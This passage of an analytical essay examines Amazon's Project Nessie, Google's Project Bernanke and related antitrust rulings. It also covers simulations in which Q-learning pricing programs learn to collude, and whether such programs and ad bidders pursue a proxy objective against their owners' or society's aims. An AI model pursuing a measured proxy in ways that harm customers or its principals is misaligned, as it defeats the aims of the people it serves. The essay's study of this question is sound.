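Amazon acknowledges that it used Nessie but disputes its purpose and results. Amazon spokesman Tim Doyle told reporters that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low (Insurance Journal, 2023). In a fuller version of the statement, published by Courthouse News, he added that Nessie ran for a few years on some products, didn't work as intended and was scrapped.

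The problem he describes is plausible. Suppose a shop lists a $20 toy at $12 by mistake, Amazon matches the price, and a third shop matches Amazon. When the first shop corrects its mistake, Amazon and the third shop can stay at $12 because each is matching the other. One of them has to raise its price first, and a program that predicts whether the other will follow could help it decide when.

The FTC counters that Amazon used Nessie on products it was already selling at a profit. Both accounts could be partly true, since a price can be profitable and still result from an accidental price war. But the alleged use of Nessie to close a budget gap, and the size of the gains, fit the FTC's account better. Amazon's claim that Nessie didn't work as intended is also hard to reconcile with the FTC's allegation that the company called it "an incredible success" internally. There is no public list of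 the affected products with their prices before and after each increase, which would help settle the matter.

No trial has yet tested these claims. In October 2024 the court unsealed an opinion allowing the FTC's federal claims to proceed, including the one about Nessie (BCLP, *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts*, 2024). At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation.

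In October 2026, Amazon asked the judge to drop the Nessie claim (*Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*, Riley, 2026). The trial was due to start in late March 2027 (*Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, Koenig, 2026), and the judge refused to postpone it (*Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*, Koenig, 2026). At the start of December, the two sides were still disputing which claims and defences the trial would cover (*FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*, Koenig, 2026).

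### Project Bernanke

Google runs both Google Ads, a tool advertisers use to bid for ad space, and AdX, an exchange where websites sell that space. A group of states led by Texas alleges that Google secretly used Google Ads to change the outcome of AdX auctions, in a program called Project Bernanke.

Google's Project Bernanke relied on second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ad Tech Explained's *Google's Project Bernanke Explained* gives an example in which Google Ads submits bids of $20 and $16 for two advertisers, and the winner pays $16. The second bid therefore determines what the website earns, even though both bids came through Google.

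A three-bid example shows how Google could allegedly exploit this. Advertisers A and B bid $10 and $8 through Google Ads, and a third advertiser bids $5 through a rival tool. All prices are per thousand views and exclude fees.

1. Google Ads holds back B's bid. A still wins, but the second-highest bid in the auction is now $5, so the website receives $5 instead of $8.
2. Google still charges A $8, as in an ordinary auction, and puts the remaining $3 into a pool.
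3. In a later auction, advertiser C bids $6 through Google Ads, and someone using a rival tool bids $8. Google Ads raises C's bid above $8, so C wins. The website receives $8, of which C pays $6 and the pool pays $2.

| | Winner | Winner pays | Website receives | Change in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First auction, ordinary rules | A | $8 | $8 | none |
| First auction, with Bernanke | A | $8 | $5 | +$3 |
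| Second auction, ordinary rules | Rival tool's advertiser | $6 | $6 | none |
| Second auction, with Bernanke | C | $6 | $8 | −$2 |

Over the two auctions, websites receive $13 instead of $14, and the missing dollar stays in the pool. The rival tool also loses an auction to a Google customer who valued the space less. If this happens often, advertisers have a reason to switch to Google Ads, because it wins more auctions for the same money.

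AdExchanger's article on the states' newly unsealed complaint describes a version called Global Bernanke, in which Google paid the website based on the lower bid and charged the advertiser based on the higher one. Google then kept the difference or used it to win a later auction. AdExchanger concludes that websites lose either way. In the example, that seems to depend on the website, at least in the short run. If the money can move between websites, as the word "global" suggests, one website loses $3 in the first auction and another gains $2 in the second.

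In a court filing, Google acknowledged that Project Bernanke existed, as Fox Business reported in *Google’s secret ‘Project Bernanke’ revealed in Texas antitrust case*, and that it did not disclose the details to websites. Google denied that the program gave it an unfair advantage and compared the data it used with the data other buying tools keep, according to ITPro's *Google secretly gamed its own ad system, lawsuit claims*.

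In the third step, Google Ads has to estimate how far to raise C's bid. An ordinary bidder would have to estimate rival bids from the auctions it had won and lost. Texas alleges that Google used information from websites' ad servers, the software that chooses which advert to show, and compares this to insider trading. Techdirt's *States' 3rd Amended Antitrust Complaint Against Google Looks A Lot More Damning* (2022) reports that the states also accuse Google of misrepresenting what kind of auction it was running.

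Project Poirot was a program in DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers. According to the Justice Department, it lowered bids on exchanges that appeared to depart from second-price rules, which shifted spending towards AdX. Lower bids can also benefit the advertiser, because when the winner pays its own bid, an advertiser that bids the full value of the space gains nothing by winning. The program's existence therefore doesn't show whether Google wanted to save its customers money or to weaken rival exchanges.

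### What the Google rulings found and ordered

In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled, in a case brought by the Justice Department and a group of states, that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges and had illegally tied its ad server to AdX. But she rejected the government's claim about advertiser ad networks, as National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains. Google ran Bernanke in that part of its business.

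Her findings also affect other lawsuits. In New York, plaintiffs asked Judge Kevin Castel to apply them to their own cases, as Castel (2025) recounts in *In Re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. He ruled that Google can't dispute its liability again, though the plaintiffs still have to prove that the violations harmed them and what they cost. Search Engine Roundtable lists four specific practices covered by the ruling:

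- First Look gave AdX the chance to buy advertising space before other exchanges.
- Last Look let AdX see the best competing price before it made its offer.
- Dynamic Revenue Share let AdX change its fee from one auction to the next.
- Unified Pricing Rules stopped websites from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for its rivals.

Neither Bernanke nor Poirot is on this list, so the April 2025 ruling doesn't prove the states' allegations about Bernanke. Their absence doesn't mean the court found either program lawful.

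Dynamic Revenue Share is the closest of the four to Bernanke. Suppose a website has an offer of $8 from another exchange, and the price in AdX is $9.50. After a 20% fee, AdX can offer only $7.60, but if it lowers its fee to 15%, it can offer $8.08 and win. Like Bernanke, this gives up some of Google's margin in auctions it would otherwise lose. A court has therefore found one program of this general kind anticompetitive, but that program ran in the exchange, not in the buying tool.

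Judge Brinkema ruled on remedies on 2 September 2026, and the court unsealed her opinion two weeks later. She refused to order Google to sell AdX or publish the code that picks the winning advert. According to National Law Review, Google must end the tie between its ad server and AdX, and stop using First Look, Last Look and Unified Pricing Rules for the sales covered by the case. It must also let competing ad servers receive AdX's bids on equal terms.

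Google must also give websites a file for each advert served, showing the candidate prices, any adjustments and why the winner was chosen. These files would make the ad server's behaviour much easier to study, but they might not reveal a program like Bernanke, because a bid that the buying tool holds back never reaches the auction. An outside monitor will have access to Google's documents, employees and source code, and could look for such a program in the code if that falls within its remit.

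AdExchanger's *The Google Antitrust Remedies Are Too Little, Too Late* points out that the remedies also require Google Ads to bid fairly on other companies' exchanges, but don't require the same of DV360, where Poirot ran. The remedies cover only open-web display advertising, so they exclude much of the video and shopping advertising that has grown in recent years.

The remedies are to last six years, though the government wanted 15. The Indian Express reported in *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* that Google said it would appeal the liability finding and that the Justice Department was considering its options. Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the decision will do little to weaken Google's monopolies.

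### What the programs did and what people chose

According to the FTC, Amazon's staff discovered that other stores followed its price increases and decided to exploit this. They used Nessie to predict which stores would follow, the FTC says, but decided themselves how much risk to accept and when to pause. Simulated Q-learners, by contrast, can arrive at high prices without anyone choosing that strategy.

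Nessie was still more forward-looking than a recommender that predicts only the next click, because it predicted how a rival would respond to Amazon's own action, and Amazon had run price tests to study those responses. But the public record doesn't show whether Nessie updated its predictions from the results of its own increases, so it's unclear whether it would have stopped raising prices if other stores had stopped following. In his 2022 message, Herrington suggested using Nessie with "some new targeting logic", so people may have revised at least part of the program by hand.

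Less is known about the learning behind Bernanke. With so many auctions, software probably made many of the decisions about which bids to hold back, how much to add to others, and where to spend the pool, and it may have learned from past results. But the idea of taking money from one auction to win another appears to have come from Google's engineers.

The case for goal-directed behaviour is stronger if the company and its software count as one system, like the thermostat and its designers in the second section. If the FTC is right, Amazon used Nessie more widely when it needed profit, paused it when higher prices were more likely to attract attention, and considered bringing it back when inflation threatened its profits. This is the kind of adaptation to consequences covered by the third test. Amazon's managers also had a wider aim, protecting the company's reputation, which the program's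 profit calculation may have left out. They could stop Nessie when pursuing profit threatened that aim, and allegedly did so several times.

These cases are some evidence that a company can use prediction software to pursue profit at its customers' or suppliers' expense, but only weak evidence that an algorithm can develop harmful goals by itself. Most of the important details about Nessie and Bernanke remain allegations.

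### What the court records leave out

The FTC's complaint against Amazon is only partly public. For example, a redaction cuts off a sentence about what happened in 2019, after years of price matching by Amazon. The FTC also chose which internal messages to quote, and the surrounding messages could change their meaning.

The companies' own records may be incomplete too. *Amazon Ordered To Give FTC Docs It Claimed Were Privileged* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge ordered Amazon to hand over several documents and recheck whether it had wrongly withheld others as confidential legal advice. In the Google case, Judge Brinkema criticised the company's "systemic disregard" of rules on preserving evidence and its misuse of legal privilege. Tech Policy Press reported that she imposed no penalty because the remaining evidence was enough to establish liability.

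A full trial may still not answer the questions that matter most here: whether Nessie's model updated itself, what exactly it was trained to predict, and how it behaved when rivals changed their rules. To win on Nessie, the FTC only has to show what Amazon did and why it was unfair. Engineers' specifications, training logs and the results of Amazon's price tests would be more useful for answering these questions than executives' emails.

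Lawsuits also give a skewed sample of pricing programs. Investigators are more likely to find a scheme that managers discussed in writing than one that a program learned without anyone noticing. So the fact that no court case has proven self-taught collusion is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

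## Whether collusion is a proxy failure or faithful profit-seeking

Suppose investigators obtained every training log and proved that a shop's pricing program had learned to keep prices high. The owner could answer that the program had done its job, because he told it to maximise profit and profit rose. The CMA considers this case possible, since advanced AI told to maximise profits may learn to coordinate even if nobody intends it to collude.

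In the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, if both firms charge 1.775, a typical learned price, together they earn about 0.20 more per period than at the Nash price. By the same demand formula, customers are about 0.27 worse off. The increase in measured profit was also what the firms wanted, and customers' interests were never part of the reward. On this view, collusion is a conflict between firms and society, and it is little evidence of what a program does when its measure differs from its owner's aim.

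One can reply that the owner wanted lawful profit, that the reward omits costs the owner will bear later, or that the program isn't very good at maximising profit.

### Lawful profit

An owner who would never fix prices with a rival presumably doesn't want software that does the equivalent. The instruction "maximise profit" would then be missing the words "within the law". The CMA suggests that firms consider adding anti-collusion constraints, for example where a pricing tool uses a language model. British firms have reason to consider this, because fines can reach 10% of annual turnover and individuals can face prosecution.

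But this reply works only if the program's conduct is illegal, and self-taught collusion often isn't. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms may still adapt to what their rivals do or are likely to do. The European Union's *Algorithmic competition* (2023), a note to the OECD, leaves open whether two self-learning programs break the law if they align prices only by reacting to each other. It mentions two proposals for extending the law. Courts could treat such repeated reactions as a form of communication, or reconsider the rule that tacit collusion is generally legal.

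Liability also depends on what the firms knew. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the administrator of a Lithuanian booking system had emailed travel agencies about a software rule that would limit discounts above 3%. The European Court of Justice held that agencies could be liable if they knew of the message. They could defend themselves by objecting publicly or by systematically departing from the rule, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms. The same analysis concludes that Article 101 doesn't cover programs that arrive at high prices without any human agreement or awareness.

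Responsibility for the software is clearer. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee working under the firm's direction, so a firm can't escape liability by blaming its algorithm. The guidelines establish who is liable for an illegal price, but they don't make it illegal for an algorithm to learn on its own to charge high prices. *Pricing algorithms throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says* (Crofts, 2026) reports that the Commission's large-scale review of pricing algorithms had found suspicious signs by March 2026. Linsey McCallum, the acting head of the Commission's competition department, stressed that investigators don't have to prove an "agreement", because a concerted practice or an exchange of sensitive information is enough.

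British law has a similar gap. Its ban on anti-competitive agreements requires a meeting of human minds, so it doesn't cover tacit coordination, according to a March 2026 summary on Mondaq. The CMA can instead open a market investigation, which needs no evidence of wrongdoing and can end with an order to sell parts of a business. In February 2026 the CMA began investigating hotel chains over a more familiar suspicion, that competitors shared sensitive information through a data company.

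American states have mostly legislated about shared software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026 according to the law firm Pillsbury, bars using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bars coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. The definition, as quoted by the law firm Troutman, covers any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. According to a passage quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss, businesses with their own proprietary tools "remain unaffected", so the law probably would not cover two shops that each built a Q-learning program.

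*AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, notes that New York's law is narrower and covers residential rents. The Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices* (2026) reports that Maryland has a ban in force and that 24 states are considering more. Its opening example is the price of milk, so these laws may concern what shops charge individual customers more than coordination between rivals.

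Federal cases also depend on whether competitors shared a tool and what they understood about it. Kelley Drye's *McDonald’s AI Pricing Lawsuit Highlights Growing Antitrust Risk* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official has warned of criminal enforcement when competitors use the same tool knowing that their confidential data will help set each other's prices. One appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same software, but noted that shared confidential data might have changed its analysis. In July 2026, another appeals court found similar claims against Atlantic City casino hotels plausible. According to a Taiwanese news report, 何's *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (2026), the Atlantic City hotels allegedly pooled private data and followed the software's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

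An owner who asks for lawful profit could therefore get the same high prices from a self-taught program. Omitting the legal constraint matters most when competitors share data or software, but in those cases people have usually chosen the arrangement that causes the problem. A constraint for self-taught programs would also be hard to write, because the law permits a program to watch a rival's price and respond to it, and the learned policies do only that.

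### Costs the reward never counts

High prices may attract new competitors, lead to fines or anger customers. These outcomes hurt the algorithm's owner, so a reward that leaves them out is a poor proxy even for the owner's selfish aims.

In Calvano and colleagues' market, a firm that charges 1.775 alongside its rival earns 0.099 more per period than at the Nash price. Suppose this extra profit attracts a third firm that would otherwise have stayed out, and all three then charge the new Nash price. Each original firm then earns 0.120 per period, which is 0.103 less than the 0.223 it would have earned at the two-firm Nash price. Ignoring discounting, the high price raises a firm's total profit only if it lasts slightly longer than the entrant stays.

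The usual reward gives almost no weight to a fine that arrives so late. With a discount factor of 0.95 and one price a day, a fine of 100 million euros a year from now counts for about 74 cents. The program would also have to experience the fine during training and connect it with prices charged long before, but it can't make that connection with a table that records only yesterday's prices.

Counting every cost might not change the owner's preference. If a firm sells only this product, the largest British fine would equal about nine months of its extra profit at 1.775. A scheme that ran for several years before anyone noticed would still be profitable, unless customers also won damages. According to the European Commission's guidelines, barriers to entry make collusion easier to sustain, while frequent entry and unstable demand make it less likely. The reply is therefore stronger for online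 retail, which new sellers can enter quickly, than for petrol stations.

Real managers seem to consider such costs. Amazon allegedly paused Project Nessie when high prices were more likely to attract attention. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, high prices never led to a fine or a new competitor, so the results can't show a program sacrificing its owner's long-term interest.

A new simulation could separate the proxy from the aim. An experimenter might let high prices attract a new competitor after a year, reward the program for profit over the next few weeks, and define the owner's aim as profit over five years. If the program kept its price high while five-year profit fell, it would pass the fifth test, which is whether a system follows its proxy when the proxy diverges from the aim, in this case the owner's.

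### Missed profits

"Faithful" is too generous a word for trained Q-learners, which often miss profitable opportunities that a true profit-maximiser would take. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the best plan against a frozen rival would have raised profit by 17.5% on average.

The owner might not mind, because the 17.5% is available only while the rival doesn't learn. If both programs became good at finding such plans, each might undercut the other until prices reached the Nash level, where profits are 31% lower than at 1.775. The two owners may be earning more because their programs are imperfect.

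Other sellers have made mistakes that no owner would welcome. In Lee's simulations, four sellers running the same language model sometimes all charged 3.00 and earned less than half the Nash profit. These mistakes reduced measured profit as well as harming the owner's interests, so they aren't evidence of a gap between the proxy and the owner's aim. They show that a program pursues its proxy badly, which still weakens the claim that it served its owner well.

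### Who would hand over the pricing

Whether the owner got what he wanted also depends on what he knew when he chose the software. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, put 300 participants in the owner's position, running firms in two-seller markets with no costs. Sellers set whole-number prices, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller, paying at most 4. If both sellers charged 4, each earned 120 a round. A seller who undercut to 3 earned 180, but only until the rival responded. Each participant played five games against changing opponents, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

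A third of the participants set all prices themselves. Another third could let a program set their prices for a whole game, and the rest could take the program's advice or override it. The program was a Q-learner that had trained against other algorithms and no longer learned. It played win-stay, lose-shift, charging 4 if both firms had just charged 4 or both had just charged 1, and charging 1 otherwise.

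Participants who could use the program knew that it had taught itself and that its objective was their long-run profit. They saw what firms had earned in an earlier experiment when neither firm, one firm or both firms used it, and practised against it for 15 rounds. They therefore had good reason to expect high profits if both firms used it.

On average, 53% handed over their pricing when they had to give up control, and 82% took the program's advice when they could override it. Both shares fell from game to game. Average profits per round depended on what the other firm did:

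| Who used the program | Full delegation | Advice only |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 120 each | 69 each |
| One firm | 57 for the user, 95 for the other | 61 each |
| Neither firm | 50 each | 70 each |

With full delegation, a participant earned more on average by using the program, whatever the other firm did, but participants increasingly chose not to use it. In the first game, full delegation led to higher prices than people reached without a program, with the lower of the two prices averaging 3.16 rather than 2.52. By the last game, that average was 2.72 with full delegation and 2.22 with advice, compared with 3.12 among people who had no program.

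Rivals who kept control of their prices caused much of the fall under full delegation. In 35% of markets with one program and one person, the person repeatedly charged 3 while the program charged 4, then matched the program's price of 1 so that it would return to 4. This cycle earns the person 105 a round, less than the 120 from always charging 4, and earns the program's owner only 15. A program that always charged 1 would have earned 45 against the same prices, but this one had stopped learning and kept returning to 4.

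Normann and colleagues attribute the undercutting to a wish to beat the opponent, because participants had seen that cooperation paid more. That is plausible, though the study doesn't measure the motive directly. If real owners also care about beating a competitor, a program that shares the market doesn't give them everything they want.

People who took advice often charged more than 1 when the program recommended 1, perhaps to end the price war sooner. But the program recommended 4 again only after both firms had charged 1, so charging more prolonged the war.

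The experiment gives limited support to the faithful-pursuit view. Many people will choose a collusive program when they can see what it earns, and those who did so in the same market received the high profits they had reason to expect. But the instructions used neutral language, the customers were simulated and nobody risked a fine. Participants reported whether they thought their opponent had used the program but not why they used it themselves, so someone who clicked "delegate" may have wanted coordinated prices or just more money.

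Owners of commercial software may know much less than these participants did. In *The ghost cartel*, Candelon (2026) warns firms that their pricing algorithm may have stopped competing without their knowledge. An owner who doesn't know about the coordination hasn't chosen it, though he might approve if he found out. Only an owner who would object can complain that his program pursued the wrong thing.

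### Whose aim is missed

The ordinary ad bidder fails its customer, the advertiser, by pursuing sales credited to ads instead of new sales. This is a failure whether or not it harms the public, because the advertiser would be better off if the bidder used a better measure. The ad bidder is therefore the clearest evidence on the fifth test, provided that the aim in question is the advertiser's and not the platform's.

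When a pricing program colludes, the public loses. One can still describe profit as a proxy, because a society that lets firms pursue profit relies on competition to make profit depend on serving customers well. Collusion breaks that link, so a program that raises profit at customers' expense passes the fifth test when measured against society's aim. But its owner never gave it profit as a stand-in for customers' welfare, and measuring profit more accurately wouldn't lower the price. The case is better evidence of what happens when an objective leaves other people out than of what happens when someone measures their own aim badly.

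If cheaper views explain the skew in the science-careers advert, the system pursued clicks per dollar against the interests of both the website, which wanted to reach both sexes, and the public, which has an interest in equal access to jobs. The advert is then stronger evidence on the fifth test than collusion is, because there is no need to settle whose aim counts. But this holds only if the advertiser wanted a mixed audience. An employer who cares only about the number of clicks gets what it paid for, and the loss falls on the people who never see the job.
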